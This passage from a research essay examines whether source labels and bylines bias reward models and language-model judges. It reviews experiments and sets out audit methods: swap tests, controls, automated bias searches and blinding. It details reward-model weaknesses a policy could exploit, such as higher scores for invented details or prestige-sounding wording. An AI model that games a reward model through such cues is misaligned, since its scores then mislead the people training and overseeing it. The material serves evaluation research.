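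The direction of the effect depended on the training data. Reward models trained on answers from Reddit gave higher scores to answers with a statement of gender, while those trained on Anthropic's collection of machine-written answers gave higher scores to answers without one. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such statements look unnatural in machine-written text. The losses in JudgeBiasBench are in the same direction as the results on machine-written data.

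They also tested the original language models before any preference training. The models' preferences differed, but after training on the Reddit data the reward models all favoured the same statements. For this kind of label, preference data seem to matter more than pretraining. For values, by contrast, Christian and colleagues found that the original model's influence persisted.

This experiment is a limited guide to current systems because its reward models read both answers together and scored the pair, whereas a standard reward model scores each answer alone. The models were also small or old, with at most 13 billion parameters.

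A statement of gender does not indicate expertise, an institution, or whether a machine wrote the answer. None of these experiments tested a trained reward model with labels such as "Answer by a consultant cardiologist" or "AI-generated". Nearly all the evidence on such labels comes from prompted language models. JudgeBiasBench gives little reason to assume that reward models would respond the same way, since the reward models' worst results were milder than the judges' for citations and more severe for stated gender and race.

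Reward models can also favour a source even when it isn't labelled. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, without indicating which model wrote each answer. Reward models ranked answers from the language model they were built on, or from a closely related one, slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

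Language-model judges may share such a preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five language models chose between unlabelled texts written by people and by AI. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Any extra preference for a model's own text averaged 1.9 percentage points, which chance could easily produce. The author runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question.

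The same judges can prefer model-written text and be biased against the label "AI". In the experiment with 14 models, the judges chose the AI-written passage slightly more than half the time when they didn't know who had written it, and 40% of the time when they did. Hiding the labels removes the penalty for being labeled as AI, but not any advantage AI-written text gets from its style.

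## Whether the wine finding predicts the behaviour of reward models

People connect the wine experiments to reward models, because people taste the wine and people also supply many of the preference judgements. An argument from one to the other needs four premises:

1. People rate identical goods differently when a cue to their quality changes.
2. Reward models learn from people's ratings.
3. The cue is present when people rate, and either the cue or something that goes with it reaches the model.
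4. Training carries the effect over from the people to the model.

If all four are true, reward models will give weight to source labels. If any is false, they may still do so for other reasons, but the wine experiments are no longer a reason to expect it.

### Premise 1: people respond to labels

Small wine experiments found that price changed ratings, but six much larger studies, mainly of other products, found no consistent effect once people had tried the product. The larger studies weaken the case for applying the wine finding to reward models, because a rater who has read both answers is more like someone who has tried a product than someone who has only seen its price.

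Experiments with labelled text are a better basis for the premise. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each person saw the same source label on every comment, or no labels. The fallacious comments averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 3.35 when labelled as human-written. The human label added 0.95 points, about 24% of the scale's range, compared with 5% to 13% for price in the wine experiments.

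The human label mostly raised the ratings of badly reasoned comments, while sound comments got similar ratings under every label. People also finished about three minutes sooner when the label said that a human had written the comments, with or without AI help, which suggests that they read less carefully. If raters of chatbot answers behave the same way, a label will do the most damage in pairs where the labelled answer is wrong.

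With the shift of 13.7 points among Queneau's readers, this makes the first premise fairly secure for text, whatever happens to the wine results.

### Premise 2: reward models learn from people

Much of the training data no longer comes from people alone. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a reward model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, trained on more than 2.4 million pairs of responses, some judged by people and some generated with AI. Another was trained on about 80,000 pairs that GPT-4o had weighted by how much better the preferred response was. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 26 million pairs that people and AI curated together.

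Some judgements come from automatic checks, such as running a program to see if it works. The comparison with wine fails for these, because a test that runs code doesn't use the source label.

AI raters do read the label, so reward models trained on their ratings might learn from raters who respond to it, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the Queneau experiment, labels shifted models' judgements 2.5 times as far as people's. But when Nahar and colleagues gave their comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratings barely changed with the label. Replacing people with AI raters could therefore strengthen the label effect in the training data or remove it, and we can't tell which from a wine tasting.

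### Premise 3: raters see the label

When raters compare responses from unnamed chatbots, no source label can influence their judgements, just as a price can't influence a blind tasting. The argument from wine therefore fails where developers collect judgements this way, and this is probably its weakest point.

But hiding the author's name doesn't remove clues within the answer. The Reddit data that Kumar and colleagues used came from four forums, covering legal advice, human resources, academic life and simple explanations. Someone answering there can write "I'm a lawyer" in their answer. Voters then see the claim, and it becomes part of the training text for any reward model trained on their votes. The premise is plausible for data from public forums and mostly false for anonymous comparisons, where only the style of an answer can hint at who wrote it.

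### Premise 4: training carries the effect over

If raters see bylines and favour them, a rough calculation suggests that a reward model doesn't need many examples to learn this preference, though the training data may still contain too few. Suppose raters choose the labelled answer 57% of the time when two answers are equally good, the rate implied by people's choices in the Queneau experiment. Over n such pairs, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.5 / √n. The seven-point excess over 50% equals two standard errors when n = (1 / 0.07)² ≈ 204, which is about a quarter of one per cent of a set of 80,000 pairs. If raters chose the labelled answer only 52% of the time, it would take 2,500 pairs.

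This is a best case, because in real pairs the answers also differ in accuracy, length and tone, and the model has to learn which words matter. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments that randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a share of the training pairs. Halving the average score gap between the two responses took swaps in 16% of pairs for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. So a reward model can learn a pattern from quite unreliable judgements. But when half of the pairs were swapped, which leaves no information about quality, scores still correlated with length, at 0.39 compared with 0.16 for the original data. A reward model trained on poor data may therefore rely on length before it relies on bylines.

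Gaebler and colleagues put a known gender bias into preference judgements and recovered it from the policy, which is good evidence that a consistent bias can pass through training. It is harder to show that an ordinary bias among raters does so. Someone reasoning from familiar human biases would have correctly expected Kumar and colleagues' reward models to respond to statements about the author, but would have got the direction wrong. After training on Reddit data, the models tended to favour answers that began "I am black", followed by "I am hispanic" and "I am white", and ranked answers with no such statement last. Nobody measured how the forums' voters reacted to these statements, so it is unclear whether the models copied them.

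Models may also favour a label for reasons that have little to do with its effect on raters. *The human-authorship halo* suggests that training on human feedback teaches models to treat human judgement as the standard, and that models learn from text about AI writing, which is often critical. Both could happen even if raters never saw the labels, and so could the inheritance from pretraining that Christian and colleagues found.

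### A reward model has nothing to enjoy

If the wine finding is about pleasure, it might seem irrelevant to reward models, because they have no experience that a price could alter.

This objection defeats only one version of the argument. In Rangel's account, the pleasure comes from an inference about the wine, and a reward model can make a similar inference from a byline without feeling anything. The four premises require only that ratings change, whether because of pleasure, inference or politeness.

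The objection matters more for deciding whether a label effect is a fault. If a price makes a drinker enjoy a glass more, the drinker has gained real pleasure. But a reward model's score is supposed to measure the answer. When a cardiologist's byline raises the score of the ibuprofen warning by half a point, the warning is no clearer or safer. The increase is justified only if the byline is evidence of something in the answer that the model can't judge well itself, such as whether the medical advice is right.

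A byline can benefit readers too, but only if it appears on the answer they read. A patient who sees a cardiologist's name may feel reassured and follow good advice more closely, a little like the people who solved more puzzles after paying more for a product. If a developer trains a chatbot with scores for labelled answers and then shows users unlabelled ones, the scores include a benefit that no user receives.

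### Whether the wine experiments add anything

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the wine experiments are unnecessary. A reward model learns from its data, so anyone who knows how often raters chose the labelled answer can predict how much weight the model gives the label.

Suppose a reward model is trained on pairs of answers from a legal forum. In each pair, only one answer says "I'm a lawyer", and voters chose that answer 60% of the time. If the model can't otherwise distinguish the answers, it will learn the same preference for answers with that claim whether the claim impressed the voters or the lawyers gave better advice.

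The sceptic is right about this model, but the voters' reasons matter for predicting what a better model will do. If the lawyers' answers were better and the voters ignored the claim, the label will affect scores less as reward models get better at evaluating legal advice. If the claim itself swayed the voters, the label will keep its effect however much the models improve. The 60% figure is compatible with both explanations. Distinguishing them requires showing people the same answer with different labels, as the wine researchers did with prices.

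The method of the wine experiments is more useful to developers of reward models than the results are. The results give developers a reason to suspect that raters respond to labels and to hide authors' names before collecting judgements, but experiments on labelled text give them a more direct reason.

### Four specific predictions

The wine finding could still be useful if it predicted details of reward models' behaviour that a general worry about biased data does not. It suggests four such details, and researchers have tested related effects in language-model judges.

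| Pattern in the wine research | Matching prediction for models | Evidence from judges |
|---|---|---|
| Price matters more to people who can't judge quality well | Labels matter more where quality is hard to judge | Weakly supported |
| Price changes pleasantness but not intensity | Labels change overall opinions but not checkable properties | Partly supported |
| Information matters before tasting but not after | Labels matter before the text but not after | Contradicted |
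| A high price can lower ratings of a poor wine | A prestigious label can lower the score of a bad answer | Untested, with some evidence against it |

None of these experiments used trained reward models, so for reward models all four predictions remain untested.

**Difficulty.** In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six language models compare 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. They added a line about each text's source, date or author, then swapped the lines. Averaged over six kinds of label, the swap shifted choices by about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. The gap between stories and factual answers was wider for some labels. Swapping "human" and "language model" moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 points on stories and 6 on facts, and Qwen3-235B's by 25 and 7.

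Dates had the opposite pattern. GPT-4o preferred text labelled as written in 2025 to text labelled 1950 by 30 points for factual answers and 16 for stories, and Llama 3 did so by 37 and 14. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper by members of the same team, also concluded that dates matter more for facts and authorship more for fiction. This fits the formula for the wine taster, in which a cue's weight also depends on how well it predicts quality. A date is much better evidence of whether a fact is current than of whether a story is good.

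A question with a definite answer can still be hard for a judge. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that false appeals to authority misled reasoning models more on factual questions than on questions of human preference, which seems to contradict the prediction. But in a chemistry example, the model accepted the false appeal because it was unsure of the facts, as a taster with a poor palate might. The null result from Nahar and colleagues is harder to explain this way, since even experts often disagree about which comments contain fallacies. *Labels, Sources and Routes* proposes a cleaner test that would vary the difficulty within one task, using answers known to be right or wrong and evidence of different strengths.

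**Opinions and checkable properties.** *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest match to "pleasantness but not intensity". Ten models rated research proposals from 1 to 10. Each proposal appeared both as the judge's own work and as another language model's, regardless of who had written it. The "own" label raised ratings of novelty by 0.24 points, excitement by 0.21 and the overall score by 0.20. It made no significant difference to expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.12.

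Excitement is a reasonable stand-in for liking, but effectiveness and feasibility are poor stand-ins for intensity because both are guesses about the future. The fall in feasibility doesn't fit the wine pattern. In the researchers' main experiment, the judges rated sets of story ingredients, such as characters and settings, on a seven-point scale. The "own" label raised all four ratings, including originality by 0.53 and coherence by a smaller but clear 0.29.

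In the Queneau experiment, swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 35 points on the exercise that bans the letter "e", a rule anyone can check by counting letters, and by 67 points on the one in Cockney dialect, which has no agreed standard. The effect was smaller where a rule applied, but still substantial. *Labels, Sources and Routes* gives better support for the prediction. On public reasoning questions with a wrong answer supplied, the label had a clearer effect on the models' ratings of that answer than on the accuracy of their final answers. The 18 model versions rated the supplied answer 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own, but their final accuracy differed by only 0.11 percentage points between the labels, with an interval from −1.25 to 1.45.

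Most reward models give a single score, so they can't show whether a label changes some ratings and not others. ArmoRM, one of the models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, scores helpfulness, correctness and verbosity separately before combining them. Comparing those scores with and without a byline placed outside the response would test this directly. The result would match the wine finding if the byline raised the helpfulness score but didn't change the verbosity score.

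Marioriyad and colleagues put their labels after both texts, and swapping "human" and "language model" still moved Gemma 3's choices between stories by 45 points. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) compared several positions directly. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge had to identify the errors in 138 records of failed tasks, with a note from a supposed expert that pointed to every type of error on the list. The note produced 77% of the largest possible increase in reported errors when it was in the opening instructions, 66% when it was in a message at the end and 43% when it was in the middle. The note recommended a verdict, so it was a much stronger cue than a byline, but it didn't have to come first to have an effect.

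It can even be harder to train models to resist late cues. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), models trained to resist misleading cues placed before a multiple-choice question were much worse at resisting them when the cues came after the answer options.

The wine result doesn't carry over to reward models because of how language models process text. In most models, the numbers that represent each word depend only on that word and the words before it. A byline before the answer can therefore change how the model represents the whole answer, somewhat as a price given before tasting can change the tasting. A byline after the answer can't do that, but it can still change the final numbers, which the model uses to produce its score. A drinker who learns the price after tasting has already formed an opinion, whereas a reward model gives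 no score until it has processed everything, including the byline.

A closer parallel would have a judge score an answer, see its label, then score it again. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) includes a related condition in which judges of summaries see shuffled source labels first and the true ones afterwards. That condition tests whether a correction undoes the effect of a false label, which is slightly different from testing whether a label has less effect when the judge first sees it after scoring.

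A grand label might lower a text's score by raising expectations that the text then fails to meet. The letter "e" exercise may be an example, since Queneau's name made the rule-breaking version less popular with people, perhaps because they expected Queneau to follow the rule. But that difference could be chance, and the models moved the other way. Nahar and colleagues' participants also gave bad reasoning higher ratings when it had the more trusted label. A reward model would learn to penalise disappointing answers only if its raters penalised them and the training data contained enough bad answers with impressive bylines.

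### What an analogy can support

The four-premise argument describes a chain of causes from raters to a reward model, and it fails if any link is missing. It isn't really an analogy. An argument by analogy would be that a reward model resembles a taster closely enough to behave like one, even if no rater saw the source labels.

Philosophers have proposed tests for when an argument from analogy deserves attention. In the 1960s Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two cases from the causal relations within each. On this view, the features that the two cases share must be the ones that produce the effect in the first case, and the second case must have everything essential to producing it. Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) develops a similar test, which requires an explicit account of how the features are connected in the known case and reasons to think that the connection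 could hold more generally.

Whether the wine analogy holds depends on how price affects a taster's judgement. If price changes the pleasure of drinking, the analogy fails, because a reward model feels no pleasure. If price matters because a noisy judge makes smaller errors by using an informative cue, the analogy holds, because a reward model's reading of an answer also contains errors, source labels may predict quality, and training rewards better predictions. But the prediction then comes mostly from the formula that covers both tasters and reward models, which would apply to reward models even if nobody had tested it on wine.

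An analogy that passes this test makes a hypothesis plausible enough to investigate, in Bartha's sense, but does not establish how probable it is or how large the effect will be. More wine tastings could measure people's response to prices more precisely, but they would add little because the weight a particular reward model gives a byline also depends on how often bylines appeared in its training data, what they predicted in that data and how well the model interprets text.

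## How to measure a reward model's sensitivity to a label

Robin Goldstein, who led the large blind tastings in the United States, later found a way to measure the effect of a price without lying about it. In the pilot experiment behind *Half-Blind Tasting*, 53 economics students and professors at Berkeley each compared two glasses of the same white wine, one from a bottle with its label and supermarket price showing and the other from a bottle in a brown paper bag. None of the tasters asked whether the wines were the same. They wrote down which they liked better and what they would pay for each.

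Of the tasters who had a $50 wine, 59% preferred the one from the visible bottle. Of the others, who had a $5 wine, only 26% did. If price and packaging had no effect, both figures should be close to 50%.

Only 18 people tasted the $50 wine, because Goldstein couldn't afford more of it, so the standard error is about 12 percentage points and 59% could easily be chance. The result for the $5 wine, with 35 tasters, is nearly three standard errors below 50%. Goldstein concluded that the low price had the stronger effect, but the evidence for this is weak, because the two effects differ by about 15 points with a standard error of about 14.

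The tasters also had to choose one wine even if they couldn't tell the two apart, so the price may only have broken ties. The visible bottle showed its design as well as its price, so either could have caused the effect. On average, the tasters would pay $4.78 more for the visible $50 bottle than for the hidden one, and $2.19 less for the visible $5 bottle. But someone who sees that a wine costs $50 may offer more for it without liking it more.

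The same test works on a reward model, which can score an answer with and without a byline. The two copies can tie, and a tester can easily score thousands of answers. But a byline, like packaging, can combine several cues. "Answer by a consultant cardiologist at a university hospital" names both a profession and an institution, so the tester has to vary them separately to find out which one affects the score.

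### The swap test

A swap test scores the same response under two labels and averages the difference:

dᵢ = r(xᵢ, yᵢ with label A) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ with label B)

label effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is a response to it, r is the reward model's score and n is the number of responses. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses the same kind of average for features such as bold type and calls it the bias strength.

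The test compares each response with itself under different bylines, so differences in quality between responses cancel out. Comparing the average scores of answers written by real cardiologists and real students would mix the effect of the byline with the effect of better advice.

Changing a label can make the rest of the text inconsistent. If an answer says "in my years of treating heart patients", a first-year student's byline makes the claim look false, and the score may fall for that reason. Demir, Shen and colleagues faced a similar problem when they changed a person's gender or race in a prompt in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). They wrote fixed rules that swap words such as "she" and "he" in the response but leave phrases such as "Black Friday" and "White House" alone. For bylines, using only answers that don't mention their author is simpler.

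### Controls

Suppose a tester scores the same answers in four versions and gets these invented averages:

| Line above the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| "Answer from a rainy Wednesday" | 0.90 |
| "Answer by a first-year medical student" | 0.85 |
| "Answer by a consultant cardiologist" | 1.15 |

The cardiologist's byline scores 0.30 higher than the student's. Compared with no byline, the cardiologist's seems to add 0.15 and the student's to subtract 0.15. But the irrelevant line about Wednesday lowers the score by 0.10, which suggests that this model penalizes any extra line at the top. Compared with the irrelevant line, the cardiologist's byline adds 0.25 and the student's subtracts only 0.05. The irrelevant line should have as many tokens as the bylines, because the model may also respond to length.

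A tester should use several irrelevant lines and several wordings of the byline, such as "heart specialist" and "senior cardiologist", because any single one might have an effect of its own. If only one wording of the byline raises the score, the model may be responding to that phrase rather than to the author's expertise.

A model that compares two answers side by side may also prefer whichever comes first. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tests AI agents that choose between items from different websites. The test shows each pair of items with the true sources and with the sources swapped, both times in both orders. Each item appears once in each position under each source, so a constant preference for the first position cancels out. The test also replaces website names inside the items with "the website", since a name left in the text would reveal the true source. It uses only pairs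 in which both items meet the same requirements of the user's request, as judged without the source.

Order can matter for trained reward models too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias related to answer order among the problems found in five high-quality reward models.

Language-model judges' answers often vary randomly, so a tester should also repeat the identical prompt. In an experiment from *Labels, Sources and Routes*, GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly, both before and after the researchers changed the identifiers of the answer options. But 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, which suggests that the new identifiers account for only about seven of the 11 changes. This estimate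 is noisy because it relies on a single repeat of 50 questions. A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so it doesn't need this control.

### When the label is in the prompt

The average difference can be misleading when the label is in the prompt, because a shift shared by every answer to that prompt doesn't affect their ranking.

Demir and colleagues encountered this problem with a Skywork reward model. The labels in their prompts described a person involved in the request, not the author of the answer. The same response scored 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described the person as white rather than black, and 0.24 higher when it described a man rather than a woman.

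To find out whether this mattered, they separated the responses by the prompt that produced them. Responses written for the white version of a prompt scored 0.33 higher under that version than under the black one. Responses written for the black version also scored higher under the white version, but only by 0.15. The average of the two, 0.24, is a harmless shift that the responses share. Half the difference between them, 0.09, is a bonus for a response scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus was 0.15. This bonus can affect training because the reward model gives higher scores to somewhat different content depending on whom the prompt describes.

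For an author's name in the prompt, a tester can check directly whether it changes the comparison between two answers:

change in lead = [r(A, y₁) − r(A, y₂)] − [r(B, y₁) − r(B, y₂)]

Here A and B are two versions of the prompt with different labels, and y₁ and y₂ are two answers. Any amount the model adds equally to both answers' scores under one label cancels out. If the result is zero for every pair of answers, the label has no effect on their order.

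### A worked audit

Suppose the tester runs the swap test with the two bylines on 400 responses, each to a different prompt. The numbers are again invented. The cardiologist's copy scores 0.30 higher on average, and the 400 differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error of the average is:

1.2 / √400 = 0.06

The 95% interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.06, or 0.18 to 0.42. An average this far from zero is very unlikely to be chance. Halving the interval's width would take 1,600 responses.

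The calculation assumes that the responses are independent. If the tester had used ten responses to each of 40 prompts, the label might have similar effects on responses to the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.2 between those effects, the variance of the average would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The standard error would rise to 0.10 and the interval would widen to between 0.10 and 0.50. *Labels, Sources and Routes* accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related questions to calculate its intervals.

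The standard deviation shows how much the label's effect varies from response to response, which the average alone does not. If the differences follow a bell curve, the cardiologist's byline raises the scores of about 60% of the responses and lowers the scores of the other 40%.

The opposite mistake is to report only how often the label raises the score. Kumar and colleagues measured this for statements of gender in seven reward models trained on the same legal-advice data. Two of the models looked almost equally sensitive, favouring one statement over another in about 94% and 92% of cases on average. Yet adding the statements to answers of different quality changed the first model's accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points and the second's by 14. The first model had less accuracy to lose, however, because it was less accurate to begin with.

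### Whether the gap is large enough to matter

Reward models use different scales, so a difference of 0.30 may be large for one and very small for another. The natural comparison is with the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt, because those answers compete with each other.

Suppose those scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. Adding 0.30 to one of two randomly chosen answers then changes which one scores higher in about 6% of pairs. If the standard deviation is only 0.3, the same addition changes the order in about 26% of pairs. The label effect therefore matters most when the candidates' scores are close, as they may be when all the candidates come from the same policy.

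When both answers in a pair carry the student's byline, the better one might score 1.00 and the worse one 0.80. If the worse answer instead gets the cardiologist's byline and the average bonus of 0.30, its score rises to 1.10, and a system that selects the highest score picks it.

The bonus varies from answer to answer, so the label won't reverse a lead every time. If the bonus has a standard deviation of 1.2, the label reverses a lead of 0.20 about 53% of the time and a lead of 1.00 about 28% of the time, although the larger lead is more than three times the average bonus. Checking only whether the average bonus exceeds the usual lead would miss these cases.

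*DynaCF* (2026) measures sensitivity by changing surface features of the preferred answer in a pair, such as its formatting. It adds the average absolute change in that answer's lead to a penalty based on how often the other answer comes out ahead. A single number is convenient for training, but an audit should report the two parts separately, because many harmless changes or a few reversals could produce the same total.

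### Whether a label can outweigh correctness

The test uses pairs of answers in which one is known to be right and the other wrong. The reward model scores each pair three times: with the same byline on both answers, with a more impressive byline on the right answer, and with that byline on the wrong answer. The fall in accuracy from the first case to the third shows how often the label outweighs correctness.

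Kumar and colleagues ran a version of this test that counted the answer forum readers preferred as correct. On questions about human resources, one of their reward models fell to 47% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, when the preferred answer began "I am a man" and the other began "I am a woman".

It also helps to measure how much correctness affects the score. Suppose that correcting one error in an answer, and changing nothing else, raises the score by 0.90 on average. A label effect of 0.30 is then a third as large as the effect of correcting an error. In the example about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong word lowered the score by only 0.01, so almost any label effect would be larger. The tester should use different kinds of errors, since a model may detect a false date more easily than a dangerous drug combination.

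A label effect is not always a mistake, so some researchers compare a model's choices with people's. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for features such as length and jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall.

Agreement with people is a poor test of whether source labels bias a reward model, because labels influence people too. A reward model that exactly copied people's preference for human authors would pass. Known correct answers are a better standard, but they don't exist for poems or much everyday advice.

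### When opposite effects cancel out

A label's average effect can be close to zero either because the label barely changes the model's scores or because it raises them in some subjects and lowers them in others. If a cardiologist's byline adds 0.60 to the scores of medical answers and subtracts 0.60 from those of legal answers, the average effect in a test with equal numbers of each will be zero.

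Wang and colleagues found this kind of difference for formatting. They studied an 8-billion-parameter reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. It strongly preferred lists in answers to how-to questions but had no such preference on a broad mixture of prompts.

A tester can look for hidden effects by averaging the size of the differences and ignoring their direction. In Demir and colleagues' test, the average difference for race was 0.24, but the average size was 0.51. For 31% of the responses, the white version of the prompt did not give the higher score. Because sizes are never negative, even a meaningless change to the text will give an average size above zero, so the tester should compare the label's average size with the average for irrelevant lines.

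Testing each subject separately is more informative but needs more data. Dividing 400 responses among 20 subjects leaves 20 in each. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error for a single subject is about 0.27, so the test would usually miss an effect of 0.30. Even if the label has no effect on any subject, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will be significant at the 5% level. A tester can choose a few subjects in advance, or treat a surprising result as a reason to collect new data on that subject.

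### Searching for cues nobody thought to test

A swap test can measure sensitivity only to labels the tester thinks of. Wang and colleagues automated the search for others. They gave a language model several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and asked which features might explain the differences in score. They then tested each suggestion on counterfactual pairs. They kept features that raised the reward model's score but made a language-model judge less likely to choose the answer, and asked for variations on them.

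The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics tested, and 10 of the candidates were confirmed on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found this preference by accident, starting from a typo in one sampled answer and moving through repeated words to extra spacing.

Another candidate, close to a source label, came from questions about made-up events, where the search suggested that the reward model favoured a short, uncited quotation from a named official or agency. Wang and colleagues followed this up by adding plausible false details to the answers. The details raised the score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the versions with them only 16% of the time. The test covered invented details in general, so it doesn't show how much an official's name adds by itself.

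They also built known preferences into a reward model to check what the search might miss. The first step was most likely to suggest features that appeared in some sampled answers but not others. A search that starts from ordinary chatbot answers could therefore miss bylines entirely, because hardly any of those answers have one. Adding a variety of bylines to the sampled answers before the search would make it more likely to suggest them.

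He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices. This model reads two answers with different scores and suggests features that might account for the difference, such as "uses bullet points". To test each suggestion, another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. He and colleagues used explanations that passed both tests as good examples for further training.

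They tested the result on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. For FsfairX, the reward model that preferred the invented "autumn hormone", the best version's explanations passed both halves 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's. For the other two reward models, the best versions' explanations passed 41% and 45% of the time. More than half of the explanations failed even after this training, so a plausible explanation of a score needs testing before anyone relies on it.

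Passing doesn't prove an explanation right either, because a rewrite can change more than one thing. In one example, two answers responded to the question "Why are waves always on land?", and the suggested feature was asking the user which type of wave they meant. Adding this clarifying question to the worse answer raised its score by 2.47, but the rewrite also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. Removing the clarifying question from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.31, so part of the larger change may have come from the deletion. Two language models gave these rewrites average marks above 9 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary, so most probably made fewer unnecessary changes than this one. A byline avoids the problem because software can add or remove it without changing the answer.

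He and colleagues then used the method to look for faults in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six suspicious preferences. One was for a "polished prestige style", which they illustrate by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". Another was for precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer look more credible. Both can make an answer sound as if an expert wrote it, but a swap test on bylines would miss them because neither is a source label.

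Another kind of search looks for answers that the reward model gets wrong, without first suggesting a feature. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used the reward model's scores to guide the writing of such answers. To find good answers with low scores, they started with a language model trained to write answers that people prefer. At each step, they chose from its most likely next tokens the one that gave the text so far a low score, with an added term meant to keep the writing fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, they used a language model trained on flipped preference judgements and chose tokens that gave the text a high score.

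A new good answer counted as a failure if it scored below the original bad one, as did a new bad answer that scored above the original good one. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the good answers were still good and the bad ones still bad. On two collections of safety-related preference judgements, the method found failures among good answers more effectively than random changes or prompting a language model with a list of features. For bad answers, it did about as well as those simpler methods.

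Pathmanathan and Huang point out that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them. If it produced a bad answer that opened with "As a cardiologist" and scored highly, the high score might be due to the claim, the confident tone, or something else. To find out, the tester would need to remove those words and score the answer again. The method also changes only the response, so it would never find a problem with metadata that the developer's software adds afterwards.

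A tester who searches many cues for the strongest ones will also overestimate their effects. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 bylines that have no effect, each on a separate set of 400 responses, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. The best byline will appear to raise the score by about 0.19 by chance, which is more than three standard errors above zero. Scoring that byline again on new responses removes this bias.

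## How to remove sensitivity to a label

A developer can hide a source label as easily as the organisers of a blind tasting cover the bottles. The developer can leave that field out of what the raters see, the text that the reward model scores, or both.

Hiding the byline only from raters still lets the reward model use it, and hiding it only from the model still lets the model learn to favour wording that goes with the bylines raters favoured. Hiding it from both prevents both problems with almost no effort, so it is the obvious place to start.

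A source is harder to hide when the answer itself reveals it. Deleting a metadata field doesn't remove a phrase like "in my years of treating heart patients", so a person or another model has to rewrite the sentence, which may also change the answer's quality. Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, rewrite research proposals in a more uniform style before the judges rated them. The stated author then affected the ratings, but the real author made no significant difference. Hiding the label should therefore have removed most of the bias in that experiment, although Chae and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether this works reliably elsewhere.

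### When the text gives its author away

A model can recognise some texts even without the author's name. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 grade 30 texts, from the openings of famous novels to anonymous forum posts, and read the reasoning it produced before each grade. In that reasoning, the model identified the author or the work for four of the five literary openings, two of the five pieces of celebrated journalism, and none of the 20 news reports, blog posts and forum posts. For one passage it wrote, "I recognize this as Orwell's work immediately".

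The four literary openings that the model recognised averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the fifth, by James Baldwin, got 8. Five texts are too few to show that recognition raised the scores, so Moëll also tested five new passages that imitated the same authors' styles with different characters and subjects. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. But Moëll points out that the imitations were also worse, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gap came from recognition or quality.

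Moëll also deliberately damaged the famous passages, for example by flattening their rhythm and removing their imagery. Making all these changes at once lowered the scores by 5.6 points, so the model wasn't simply rewarding a famous name. But heavy rewriting also makes a passage harder to recognise, and a model may recognise an author without mentioning it. The study shows that a model can sometimes recognise an author whose name is hidden, but it can't show how many points recognition adds.

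Few cardiologists have a recognisable writing style, so a reward model is unlikely to identify one by name. It could still infer the profession from the vocabulary.

### One training pair for a byline

Blinding works only while the byline stays out of the input. If a byline gets in, for instance because a policy writes one, the reward model may still give it the weight it learned to give bylines in pretraining. The alternative is to train the reward model to give bylines no weight.

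Take the ibuprofen warning, which scores 1.2 with the cardiologist's byline and 0.7 with the student's. The developer adds the two copies to the training data twice, once with the cardiologist's copy as the winner and once with the student's. Together the two entries form a tie, with an average loss of:

loss = −½ × [ln sigmoid(m) + ln sigmoid(−m)]

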